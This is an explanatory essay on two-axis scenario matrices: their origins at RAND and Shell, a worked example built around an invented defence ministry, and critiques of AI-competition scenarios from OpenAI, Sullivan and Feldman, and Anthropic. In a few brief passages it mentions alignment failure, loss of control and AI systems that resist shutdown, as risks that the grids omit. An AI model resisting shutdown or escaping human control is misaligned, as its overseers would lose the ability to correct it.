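# Two-axis scenario matrices for AI in national security

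## What a scenario matrix is and where it came from

A scenario matrix is a tool organisations use to plan for an uncertain future. Planners choose two uncertain factors, draw each as a line between two contrasting ends, and cross the lines to make a grid of four boxes. For each box, they write a short account of how that future could come about. Businesses have used these grids since at least the 1980s, and military planners have adopted them too.

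A defence ministry preparing for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might decide that the most important and least predictable questions are whether AI will improve quickly or slowly and whether the United States or China will be ahead. Combining the possible answers gives four futures.

| | United States leads | China leads |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capability pace | American laboratories pull far ahead within a few years, and allies depend on access to their systems | China has the strongest systems first, and Washington has little time to respond |
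| Slow capability pace | The American lead is modest, and how well armies and firms use AI counts for more than who has the newest model | China builds up an advantage gradually, through industry and exports |

The ministry takes a plan it already has, such as a ten-year programme to buy computing capacity, and asks how it would fare in each box, without having to decide which box is most likely. Jay Ogilvy, a co-founder of the consultancy that made the matrix famous, compares the scenarios to a wind tunnel and the plan to a model aeroplane in *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015), an essay for the geopolitical forecasting firm Stratfor. Some options look good in every scenario, and an organisation can start on those at once. If no single strategy suits every scenario, Ogilvy advises preparing one for each and then watching for early signs of which scenario is arriving.

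### The vocabulary

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, written to test plans. Forecasters give a best estimate, usually by assuming that recent patterns will hold, while scenario writers describe several futures and explain what would bring each about. In *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) warn against confusing the two. They say that oil prices of $20 and $40 are merely alternative forecasts, and that a scenario needs the chain of events and decisions leading to the price.

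Every exercise starts from a focal question, the decision or concern that the scenarios have to inform. Ogilvy wants this question to stay close to the client's business, such as whether to build a new factory near São Paulo. A driving force is a factor outside the planner's organisation that shapes the future being studied, such as migration, trade policy or a new technology.

Planners treat the course of some driving forces, called predetermined elements, as settled and therefore the same in every scenario. The French economist Pierre Wack, who led much of Shell's early scenario work, used a flood as an example in *Scenarios* (1985). When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the water has not yet reached the cities downstream, but anyone who knows about the rain can predict to within a day or so when it will reach each one. A critical uncertainty, by contrast, is a driving force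 that planners judge both very important and very unpredictable. It can be drawn as an axis, whose contrasting ends are called poles. Two axes make four quadrants.

In the ministry's grid, capability pace and national lead are the critical uncertainties. The size of each country's workforce in ten years could be a predetermined element, since those future workers are already alive.

Capability pace means how fast the most capable AI systems improve. At the fast pole, a planner might place artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, or even superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all such tasks. The grid above treats AI as something that states own and use, which leaves out several other possibilities. An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Loss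 of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system, usually because of an alignment failure. AI agency means that AI systems act as players with their own choices and effects, and not only as tools of a state or firm. An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone can download and run it, including groups that no government controls.

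### From nuclear war to oil

Scenario planning came out of American nuclear strategy. Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, urged officials to think through the consequences of a nuclear war in detail. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) recounts that he became notorious for arguing that such a war was both possible and survivable. By the mid-1960s he was also working on economic and social questions, and in 1969 the Hudson Institute, where he was now based, began a study of the future of the corporation. He found a receptive audience among corporate planners, many of whom had come to distrust forecasts that extrapolated from recent economic data and ignored political and social change.

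A similar practice had developed in France around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), the Americans came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French concentrated on what ought to happen. Shell's planners knew both schools but followed neither, requiring only that a scenario be plausible. Scholars call the resulting tradition intuitive logics. In this tradition, a group builds scenarios by reasoned judgment about causes, usually without probabilities. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* gives two other names for it, the "Shell approach" and the "SRI school", the latter named after the Stanford Research Institute.

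Shell's interest began with the shortcomings of the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven planning system it introduced in 1965 that looked six years ahead. Executives soon noticed that many of their commitments ran well beyond six years, and that the system got a good deal wrong even within that period. Also in 1965, Jimmy Davidson, a head of planning, asked Ted Newland, a company veteran, to start thinking about the long term. From 1967 they drew on the Hudson Institute's expertise, as Polytechnique Insights' *Case study how Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* describes. Wack, until then at Shell's French company, joined them in London around 1971.

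The first London scenarios Wack describes, from 1971, covered four futures. In one, the existing plan continued without surprises. In the others, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax take, economic growth halved, or coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Wack thought the set was respectable but found that it had no effect. Managers who routinely risked millions on exploratory drilling couldn't use it, because it presented raw uncertainties without giving them a basis for judgment.

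So the planners studied the actors. They asked what Iran or Saudi Arabia would want, given its reserves and its capacity to spend oil money at home, and concluded that the producers would sooner or later restrict output. In September 1972 they presented six new scenarios in two families. The A scenarios assumed a disruption of supply and differed in whether the response came from private enterprise, came from government, or did not come at all. The B scenarios assumed that there would be enough oil, and the planners designed them largely to show managers how implausible that assumption was. One B scenario required three miracles. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at the same time. Producing countries would have to deplete their one valuable resource to suit their customers. And there could be no wars or accidents anywhere, because no spare capacity would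 remain.

This set did win the attention of top management, but Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. He concluded that managers decide within a mental model of how the world behaves, and that a report changes nothing if it leaves that model intact. From then on, he aimed to change the model. Wack likened the company to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. The 1973 scenarios treated a sharp rise in oil prices as predetermined but left open its timing, its size and how governments would react.

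The oil embargo of October 1973 made the method's reputation, though accounts of Shell's foresight differ. Shell's company history portrays its decision makers as ready for the worst because they had already imagined it. But *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) reports that the January 1973 scenario book had oil reaching at most $6.15 a barrel, in its crisis scenario. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, writes that he had privately guessed $10 to $12. The A family of scenarios also tied the disruption to a price negotiation due in 1975. Shell's planners therefore foresaw the kind of event and its causes, but not its date or size.

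Historians have also questioned whether the scenarios served only to open minds inside the company. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the historian Jenny Andersson argues that Shell used them to answer arguments about oil from the producers' cartel OPEC and from the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to economic growth. Wack's own article gives this some support, since it describes how Shell's management decided in 1972 to brief the governments of the main oil-consuming countries on what its planners expected.

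### Who introduced the grid

Bishop, Hines and Collins's 2007 review of more than twenty techniques, *The current state of scenario development*, credits Wack with creating the matrix in the 1970s and Peter Schwartz with popularising it. Wilkinson, who spent nearly a decade on Shell's scenario team, and Kupers, who was an executive at the company, give a different history. They interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario work and write that the two-by-two matrix was "never core to the Shell practice". People associate it with Shell because Schwartz, who ran the scenario team there in the early 1980s, promoted it afterwards as a consultant.

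In the late 1960s Shell asked a dozen of its operating companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead, and Wack drew a two-axis matrix when he took on the exercise for France. One axis was the supply of natural gas, large or small. The other was whether the French oil regime would stay as it was or liberalise under European rules. The exhibit in his article is dated 1970, but *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* dates the work to 1968 and adds that no surviving notes explain why he chose those two variables.

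He decided that combining obvious uncertainties was little help in making decisions. Working out all four boxes in the detail of a normal Shell plan would have almost quadrupled the labour, and the resulting strategies were obvious, simplistic and at odds with one another. He did value one by-product of the exercise: by studying how the uncertainties affected each other, he saw that some outcomes were bound to happen and that others could not. The search for such predetermined elements became the core of his method, which is rather different from a grid, where the planner begins by accepting two uncertainties as open.

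A second matrix in the same article sorted oil-exporting countries by the size of their reserves and their capacity to absorb oil revenue, but it produced no scenarios.

The sets of scenarios that Shell's managers saw in London do not look like the products of a grid either. Each of the four scenarios from 1971 changed something different, so no pair of axes generates them. The team produced six in 1972. By the mid-1970s three had become common, which tempted managers to treat the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 the team normally wrote two. On this evidence, Wilkinson and Kupers are right about Shell's practice, and Wack deserves credit only for an early experiment with a grid that he later put aside.

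The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) may be the method's other source, though the evidence is circumstantial. In *Scenario planning*, the institute, now SRI International, counts itself among the first to formalise scenario planning and lists Shell among the users of its approach. This is SRI's account of its own achievements, and it does not mention the grid. Fosbrook's chapter on SRI reproduces diagrams of alternative future histories labelled "adept–inept" and "open/closed". These labels are pairs of opposites, like the ends of a matrix's axes, but they are arranged on a branching tree. Before he went to Shell, Schwartz was a colleague of Willis Harman, who directed this work at SRI.

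Ogilvy's essay for Stratfor describes a matrix from 1984, three years before the founding of the consultancy that spread the method. It was made for one of the three big Detroit carmakers, and its axes were fuel prices and consumer values. One quadrant combined cheap fuel with buyers who had neo-traditional tastes. Ogilvy calls this the official future, the one the company had been planning on for decades. The other three quadrants led the client to think harder about smaller cars, minivans and sport utility vehicles. Ogilvy does not say who ran the exercise, but one axis was consumer values, and he was research director of SRI's Values and Lifestyles programme in the 1980s, according to Trackii's *Jay Ogilvy*.

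That consultancy was Global Business Network, which began in 1987. Its founders included Ogilvy and two former members of Shell's planning department, Schwartz and Napier Collyns, so the firm combined the traditions of SRI and Shell. Schwartz presented the approach to general readers in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). The publisher's description of the book presents its techniques as originally Shell's, which may help explain why later reviewers credited Wack with the matrix.

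The grid suited the workshops where consultants met clients. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a guide for facilitators, allows more than two uncertainties but cautions that participants find extra dimensions hard to keep track of. Ogilvy prefers four scenarios because, with three, people are tempted to choose the moderate one. Shell had run into this problem and cut its scenarios from three to two.

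In 2007 Bishop and colleagues complained that the technique dominated the field so much that most practitioners did not know any other existed. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) note in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* that researchers call it the "standard" approach, but they find that practitioners within the intuitive logics tradition interpret it in significantly different ways.

### Into defence and intelligence work

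People from Global Business Network brought scenario planning back to the armed forces, which had first paid for it. In 2003 Schwartz and his colleague Doug Randall wrote a scenario of abrupt climate change for the Pentagon. It introduced defence planners to the method without a two-axis matrix, since it described a single future in detail.

The axes themselves appear in teaching material for officers. In *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, Mitchell sets out to "return scenario planning to its military roots". A full exercise takes between two weeks and several months, which Mitchell considers unrealistic for serving commanders. Mitchell therefore shortens it to about ten hours over two days, for twelve to fifteen participants from different specialisms. They agree on a focal question with a horizon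 of about five years, rate driving forces as high, medium or low for impact and for uncertainty, and from these identify "axes of uncertainty". Mitchell adapted the procedure from a handbook for business leaders by Bill Ralston and Ian Wilson. The article carries a notice that it does not represent official policy, so it is evidence of what some military educators teach, not of what the Pentagon requires.

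The matrix's history in intelligence work is harder to trace. Analysts have a technique called quadrant crunching, which an anonymous online guide, IrregularChat Wiki's *Quadrant Crunching*, takes from a 2015 text by Beebe and Pherson. The analyst breaks the leading hypothesis into its parts, picks out the critical dimensions and crosses them in two-by-two matrices to generate alternatives. The matrices look the same as a consultant's, but the analyst starts with an explanation that may be wrong rather than, as Schwartz and Ogilvy do, with a decision the client has to make.

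## How a matrix is built, from question to four futures

To build a matrix, a group starts with a question, lists dozens of factors that bear on it, cuts the list to two, and writes four stories from those two. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into eight stages, following a handbook by George Cairns and George Wright. Afterwards the group picks warning signs and tests its plans.

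Suppose the defence ministry of a medium-sized American ally asks, in late 2026, what AI posture it should adopt for 2032. Posture here means which AI systems to buy, whose models to depend on and how much computing capacity to own.

### From a question to a ranked list

That sentence sets the ministry's focal question and horizon. The horizon affects which factors are uncertain. For example, planners can already count the potential recruits of 2032, but not those of 2060.

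The ministry then decides who will take part. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual group as senior managers from one organisation, working with an outside facilitator. Some facilitators also invite "remarkable people", meaning outsiders with expert knowledge or unconventional views. The basic method does nothing to offset differences in status, so junior participants may keep unpopular opinions to themselves. In a ministry with many officers, this could affect every later judgment.

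Participants write driving forces on sticky notes, first alone and then as a group. A checklist helps them cover politics, economics, society, technology, the natural environment and law. One sample note in Wright, Bradfield and Cairns's slides, *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, is numbered 124, so the pile can grow large.

To make the pile manageable, the group draws arrows from causes to effects until the notes form clusters, each leading to a single outcome. In one cluster from the slides, interest rates, land zoning and developers' interest all feed into the growth of inner-city housing. Clusters have no direction at this stage, so this one shows what affects housing growth without assuming that growth will rise or fall. In the ministry's workshop, notes about export controls, chip factories, research talent and state spending might all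 join a cluster called "which state leads".

One officer writes "how fast our own units adopt AI". This will matter a great deal in 2032, but the facilitator removes the note. Wright and colleagues explain in their 2019 article that driving forces lie largely outside the organisation, and that in the basic method the organisation is not an actor in the stories. The ministry wants to test its own choices, so they cannot also be part of the test conditions.

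Next the group judges each remaining force by its impact on the focal question and by how uncertain its outcome is. The scores below, from 1 to 10, are invented to show how the procedure works and are not evidence about AI.

| Driving force | Impact (invented) | Uncertainty (invented) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability pace | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Which state leads in AI | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Alignment failure in widely used systems | 8 | 8 | 16 |
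| AI agency | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Access to powerful AI by non-state actors | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Whether Washington shares its best models with allies | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Supply of advanced chips | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Public and legal acceptance of military AI | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Electricity for data centres | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Number of people of recruiting age | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The number of potential recruits matters but is hardly uncertain, so the group sets it aside as a predetermined element.

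Planners can also treat something as settled because doing so is convenient. *Dealing with prognostic uncertainty* (van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster, 2007) draws on observations of professional futurists at Dutch government planning agencies and research institutes between 2001 and 2005. In one meeting, the futurists were worried about how little they knew of certain effects on health and ecosystems. One of them proposed relying on the official European norm. A colleague objected that this was hiding behind the norm, and the reply was that at least "we have got rid of that very large uncertainty". The ministry would be doing the same if it treated a government's promise to keep humans in control of weapons as a fact about 2032.

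### Choosing the axes and naming the poles

In their slides, Wright and colleagues plot the clusters by impact and predictability and pick the two that combine the greatest impact with the least predictability. Adding up the ministry's scores has the same effect, and the two highest totals go to how fast AI capabilities advance and which state leads.

Many groups rely less on arithmetic. Serious Insights' *The Scenario Planning Matrix*, a practitioner's guide, starts with a vote on the uncertainties. It calls building the matrix the most intellectually challenging analysis in a project and also the most intuitive, which makes it hard to teach.

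Alignment failure, AI agency and access by non-state actors drop out at this step because they ranked third, fourth and fifth, and a matrix has only two axes. Nobody in the group called them unimportant or predictable. The margin is small enough that if the group had given alignment failure an impact of 10 instead of 8, its total would have been 18, and it would have replaced the question of which state leads as an axis. Real planners have other reasons for passing over these forces, but in this example the two-axis limit is enough to exclude them.

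An axis has to meet five conditions, drawn from different sources. Almost all the sources include impact and uncertainty, for example the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (a 2009 literature review by RAND researchers) and Alberta CoLab's *Scenario Matrix* (a short Canadian government guide). The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is one of the few to ask whether the forces affect each other.

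| Test for an axis | Who states it | How the ministry's two axes do |
|---|---|---|
| High impact | European Environment Agency, Alberta CoLab, Wright and colleagues (slides) | Both score 9 |
| High uncertainty | The same three | They score 9 and 8 |
| Outside the client's control | Wright and colleagues (2019 article) | Both pass, since a medium-sized ally has little influence over either |
| Independent of the other axis | UNDP, in part | Doubtful |
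| Two plausible poles | Derbyshire and colleagues, Alberta CoLab, Wright and colleagues (slides) | Both pass, once the group has defined the poles |

The guides do least to ensure that the two axes are independent, although the grid depends on it. Four separate futures make sense only if either pole of one axis can occur with either pole of the other. Neither Alberta CoLab's five steps nor the eight stages in the slides include a check for this. UNDP tells planners to look at how drivers influence one another, but adds that drivers with many links are often high-impact. A group that follows this advice may therefore favour forces that are linked to each other. The ministry's axes could have this problem, because a country whose AI systems speed up its own research may pull away from its rival.

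Each axis now needs two poles. UNDP says they should be clear and specific, but its own example mixes speed and fairness on one axis, with "rapid, equitable adoption" of AI at one end and "slow, uneven adoption" at the other. This leaves no place for rapid, uneven adoption, which is surely one of the more likely outcomes.

The ministry tries to define its terms more strictly. At the fast pole, AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors by 2029, and by 2032 they outperform experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. At the slow pole, progress levels off in 2028, and the systems of 2032 are mostly cheaper versions of the 2028 ones. A state leads if its best systems beat the other state's on a set of tests that the ministry chooses now.

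Planners are usually told to choose the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible. Those in Shell's tradition prefer plausibility to probability because thinking about probability is supposed to tie people to past experience. Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether the word "plausible" has the intended effect, using a simulated exercise on either the coronavirus pandemic or the British housing market. Participants gave a low and a high extreme value for a set of outcomes. Some were asked for "probable" extremes, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. The probable and plausible values did not differ significantly, but the surprising values were more extreme. The participants worked as individuals, so a facilitated group might behave differently. Still, a ministry that asks its staff for a plausible fast pole may get the pace they already expect.

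In 1999 a US commission on national security, led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, examined twenty scenario studies. Five followed Shell's method very closely and six used variants of it. According to the European Environment Agency, the commission found that all twenty tended to extrapolate from current concerns.

### Four stories and what to do with them

The ministry divides its participants into four sub-groups and gives each a quadrant. A story needs the main events, their order and an explanation of why each one happens.

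In the fast, American quadrant, a US laboratory hands most of its research over to AI systems in 2028, and its lead over Chinese rivals grows from months to years. Washington fears theft, so it supplies the strongest models only to allies that accept American inspectors in their data centres. By 2032 the ministry has excellent tools, but the US government can switch them off.

In one scenario, China builds power stations and chip factories faster than the United States, and a Chinese laboratory is the first to automate its research, in 2028. Two years later the Chinese armed forces are finding flaws in other countries' software faster than anyone can repair them. The ministry's American suppliers have fallen a generation behind, and members of the alliance are arguing about whether to negotiate with Beijing.

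Progress may instead level off while American firms are ahead. Investors lose patience in 2028, several AI companies merge, and their models become ordinary products that any ally can buy. The ministry's expensive new data centre is half empty. Armies that trained their people and organised their data benefit most.

In the remaining quadrant, progress levels off and China leads. Its models are only slightly better than American ones, but it puts them into cheap drones, ships and factory robots, which it exports in huge numbers. By 2032 the ministry has trouble finding equipment without Chinese parts.

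All four stories are about governments and the companies they can regulate, and in each one AI systems do what their owners intend. The writers could add a rogue AI system or a terrorist attack to any of them, but it would be an incident in a story about American or Chinese power rather than the main problem the ministry has to plan for.

Since people from the same organisation tend to see the world in similar ways, Wright and colleagues recommend in their 2019 article that the other sub-groups criticise each finished story. They also suggest having participants play outside parties, because research has found that acting out a role leads to better decisions than thinking about it. Someone could play a Chinese official or the head of an American laboratory.

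The ministry takes its warning signs from the finished stories, choosing events that would show up early in one future and not in the others. For example, a laboratory might report that AI now runs most of its research, or investment might fall for several quarters in a row. The ministry can also track the gap between American and Chinese systems on its chosen tests. According to a study of Nokia and the Norwegian oil company Statoil, described in the same article, combining scenarios with this kind of monitoring gives managers a continuous service, while scenario exercises alone tend to be occasional. But a team that looks only for signs from these four stories would not track stolen models or AI systems that resist shutdown.

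Finally, the ministry tests its options in every quadrant. Organisations usually do this informally, with ticks and crosses. Wright and colleagues' slides describe a more careful procedure that Paul Goodwin and George Wright developed. For each objective, planners rank every combination of strategy and scenario from best to worst, then add up each strategy's ranks. The invented ranks below cover three options in four scenarios, which makes twelve combinations. They use a single objective, that the ministry's AI systems should keep working in a crisis, and 1 is the best rank.

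| Option (all ranks invented) | Fast, US leads | Fast, China leads | Slow, US leads | Slow, China leads | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on American models | 1 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 27 |
| Build a national data centre and run open-weight models | 7 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 29 |
| Sign short contracts with several suppliers | 6 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 22 |

Short contracts have the lowest sum, so the procedure provisionally selects them, but they do very badly if progress is fast and China leads. The national data centre has the highest sum, but a cautious minister might prefer it because it never ranks lower than ninth. Adding the ranks also gives each quadrant the same weight, even if the ministry thinks some of the four futures are more likely than others.

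The slides add three questions for guarding against rare, severe events. Can the organisation scale the option up or down later? Does the option diversify what the organisation already relies on? Can the organisation insure against the worst outcome? Short contracts do well on the first two questions but not the third, because no insurer could cover a Chinese lead.

### What the axes are for

So far the ministry has treated the axes as the structure that produces its scenarios, but not all practitioners see them that way. Ramirez and Wilkinson distinguish two interpretations of the axes, "grid" and "frames", and argue that the method's apparent simplicity hides the choice between them.

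The two labels suggest that someone who sees a grid treats the axes as scales, so every possible future has a position on them and each story has to match its corner. Someone who sees frames would treat the quadrants as four contrasting ways of looking at the same situation, and care less about exact positions. For example, a general who asks how fast "fast" is wants a grid, while one who asks what the ministry would worry about if China were ahead is using the quadrant as a frame.

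Susan van 't Klooster and Marjolein van Asselt saw a disagreement of this kind develop within one team. For *Practicing the Scenario-Axis Technique* (2006), they attended more than twenty meetings of a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research and studied its documents. According to the European Environment Agency's summary of their findings, the team at first saw the axes as a backbone, believing that two forces really were the most important and that the scenarios would follow from them. To identify these forces, the team consulted stakeholders through a Delphi survey, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The stakeholders largely rejected the idea of choosing only two forces.

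The team then began to describe the axes as a scaffold, which would help to organise the workshops and could be removed once the scenarios were built. Some members were uncomfortable with removing the axes altogether and called them a foundation. They thought nobody could prove that these two forces mattered most. But the team had used the axes, so showing them was more transparent, and some readers would expect to see them. The team never settled the disagreement, and it published several documents that treated the axes differently. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt argue that such conflicting views can coexist even in a successful project. Their evidence comes from one project at one agency, so it cannot show how common these disagreements are.

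Treating the axes as a backbone implies that the ministry cut alignment failure because it mattered less than the two forces chosen as axes. If the axes are a scaffold, the writers can remove them after the workshop and bring alignment failure back into the scenarios.

### The practical case for two axes

Planners need a good reason to keep only two axes, because doing so leaves out so much. *Scenario Building*, published by the French futures studies centre Futuribles, lists speed, flexibility and the diversity of the group among the technique's hallmarks. Nobody needs a computer model or training in statistics to take part, so a general, a software engineer and a budget official can all debate the same matrix.

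Adding more axes quickly makes this impractical. FoAM's *2x2 uncertainty* points out that one uncertainty gives two scenarios along a line, two give a matrix, and three give a volume. Each axis has two poles, so every added axis doubles the number of scenarios. If the ministry kept alignment failure as a third axis, it would have eight futures to write. Adding AI agency and non-state access would bring the total to thirty-two, too many for a minister to remember. For groups with more than three uncertainties, FoAM suggests drawing several separate matrices.

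There is also some evidence that simple scenarios are easier to use. The European Environment Agency describes workshops that Groves and colleagues held for managers, technical staff and elected officials connected with a water agency in southern California. Participants saw the uncertainties of climate change in three forms: traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts, and scenarios that analysts had derived from a large set of computer runs. They found the traditional scenarios the most objective and the easiest to understand and explain to decision-makers. But they said these scenarios gave them less of the information they needed for planning, and they rated the computer-derived ones most useful for choosing between plans.

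## The axes that national-security AI scenarios use

The invented ministry chose capability pace and national lead as its axes. Organisations that publish scenarios about AI and national security tend to choose similar factors, although they define them differently and some use more than two. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, have each published a set of scenarios about competition between the United States and China. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and a co-author have also published a set.

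### OpenAI's four futures

*AI Global Scenario-Planning*, by Sam Brannen of OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, describes four ways the competition could go over two years. It appeared in the company's newsletter, probably in December 2025 or early January 2026. The newsletter's archive, *The Prompt*, lists it directly before a post about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China* (2026) dates that later post to mid-January.

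Brannen assumes that only two countries can build AI at scale, and names two drivers. One is compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run AI. The other is "AI adoption and diffusion", which here means commercial uptake, or how widely consumers, companies and governments at home and abroad use a country's AI. DataFunTalk, in *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, describes how the original diagram arranges the four futures.

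| | Low US relative compute | High US relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| High US adoption and diffusion | The US Standard | America's AI Century |
| Low US adoption and diffusion | Global AI with Chinese Characteristics | China's AI+ World |

In America's AI Century, the US clears its infrastructure bottlenecks, builds far more compute and pulls ahead in model performance and worldwide use. In the US Standard, American construction slows and China gains compute, but Chinese models still lag. Other countries keep choosing American AI because they trust it and because of their alliances.

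China's AI+ World has the opposite result. The US keeps adding compute, but more and more countries prefer a Chinese partner for cost, customisation and scale. The remaining quadrant, Global AI with Chinese Characteristics, requires the most changes at once: relief from export controls, Chinese technical breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown. China then leads in models, chips and adoption.

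Both axes measure the position of the United States, so the best result for Washington is at the top right of the grid and the worst is at the bottom left. Third countries matter only as customers. An AI accident that hurt both powers equally would not change the world's position on either axis.

The vertical axis also determines which country leads in each quadrant. America leads in both upper quadrants and China in both lower ones, whatever happens to compute. The horizontal axis affects how the leading country gained its lead.

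Relative compute has another drawback as an axis, because it can fall for two different reasons and both put the world in the left-hand column. American companies might fail to get power and permits for their data centres, or China might learn to make better chips. Washington would respond to the first by building at home and to the second, perhaps, by tightening export controls. Brannen's list of signs to watch is more precise than the axes, since it separates Chinese progress on compute from market share abroad and from adoption in the two home markets.

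### Eight worlds for American strategy

Sullivan wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for *Foreign Affairs* with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the US government. They think most arguments about AI policy rest on hidden assumptions about how the technology will develop, and want policymakers to state those assumptions. They use three questions to draw them out.

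The first of the framework's three questions is whether AI will reach superintelligence, defined as AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or stay "bounded and jagged". Bounded means that progress hits limits, at least for a while. Jagged means that a system might be superb at mathematics or coding and still struggle with judgment. The second question is whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, for example by stealing a model or by distillation (training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one). The third is whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems or concentrating on using and copying what exists. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight worlds.

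| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0", tighten export controls to the limit, seek ways to manage the risks with Beijing |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, avoid emergency mobilisation, slow down where safety requires it |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare the country for attacks that use AI |
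| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Weigh holding back against using a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily, keep export controls, get American systems into wide use early |
| Six | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education and industry, and export with care |
| Seven | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing | Make the spread of American AI abroad a core of foreign policy, and consider open release |
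| Eight | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing | Let expected revenue guide investment, and compete on deployment as with 5G networks |

These worlds are less detailed than the ministry's stories. Sullivan and Feldman describe the conditions in each world and the policies that would suit them, but say little about the events that lead there. That may be why three axes are manageable for them, since readers only need to look up a policy in a table of eight cells rather than remember eight plots.

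Worlds One and Two both have superintelligence that is hard to copy and differ only in whether China is racing, yet they call for very different policies. If China is racing, Washington might have to mobilise public money and industry on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with military-style secrecy. If China is not racing, such a programme is probably unnecessary, and the US can slow its most advanced work unilaterally so that safety keeps up. A government that wrongly believed China was racing could start a dangerous race needlessly, while one that failed to recognise a real race could lose it.

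In Worlds Five and Seven, AI is bounded and China is racing, and the two worlds differ only in how easy it is to catch up. If copying is hard, Sullivan and Feldman want the US to protect its models and keep its export controls. If copying is easy, they say secrecy gains little and the US may do better to release safe versions of key systems openly or license them widely. Export controls might then even hurt the American effort to spread its own technology.

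Sullivan served in the Biden administration, which restricted China's access to advanced chips, so he has reason to defend such controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the restrictions partly to officials' fear that whoever reached AGI first would dominate for good. The matrix nevertheless includes worlds in which such controls do little. In World Three, for instance, they become "essentially useless" if China has developed its own alternative to American compute.

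The two authors acknowledge that yes-or-no axes have limits. China may take a middle path, catching up may be only somewhat hard, and AI may be very powerful and still have gaps. They suggest thinking in probabilities along each axis and acknowledge that American decisions can affect which world arrives. They want policymakers to take the world they consider most likely as a base case, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst of the others. Shell's planners would have objected to the probabilities, but a base case at least keeps readers from treating all eight worlds as equally likely.

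Loss of control comes up only in the half of the matrix with superintelligence. In World One it gives Washington and Beijing a shared interest in managing risks, and in World Four it is one of the dangers the United States could use a brief lead to guard against. Sullivan and Feldman say the concern shifts towards misuse in World Five. None of the three questions covers whether a superintelligent system would do what its developers want, so a planner cannot compare a world where it does with one where it does not.

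They do mention that such an axis could come later. If superintelligence proves to be within reach, they write, limited progress is ruled out and a new axis could separate beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. By then there might not be much time to plan, because several of their own superintelligence worlds leave the government only a short window to act.

### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, uses a single decision instead of a two-axis grid. Its two scenarios depend on whether the US government acts to stop Chinese companies from getting American chips and copying American models.

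In the first future, officials close loopholes in the export controls and disrupt distillation. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Democracies use the time to set rules for the technology, and the US gains leverage over Beijing in talks on AI and trade.

In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing puts them to use faster than its rivals. Chinese hackers get into more of the world's critical infrastructure. Data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries, running slightly weaker but cheaper models.

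The pace of AI progress is a predetermined element in both accounts, since Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 whatever Washington decides. The remaining variable is a choice by the US government, which the paper is meant to persuade. The ministry's facilitator, by contrast, kept the client's own choices off the axes. Anthropic's scenarios show what a policy is meant to achieve, but they do not test whether it would work.

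A test would also need a future in which the US tightens its controls and China catches up anyway, and one in which the US does nothing more and keeps its lead.

Some evidence supports the first of these. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three while the US steadily added export controls. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies stayed close because they still had access to restricted chips. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which current export law does not cover. On this view, the controls work where they apply and should be applied more widely.

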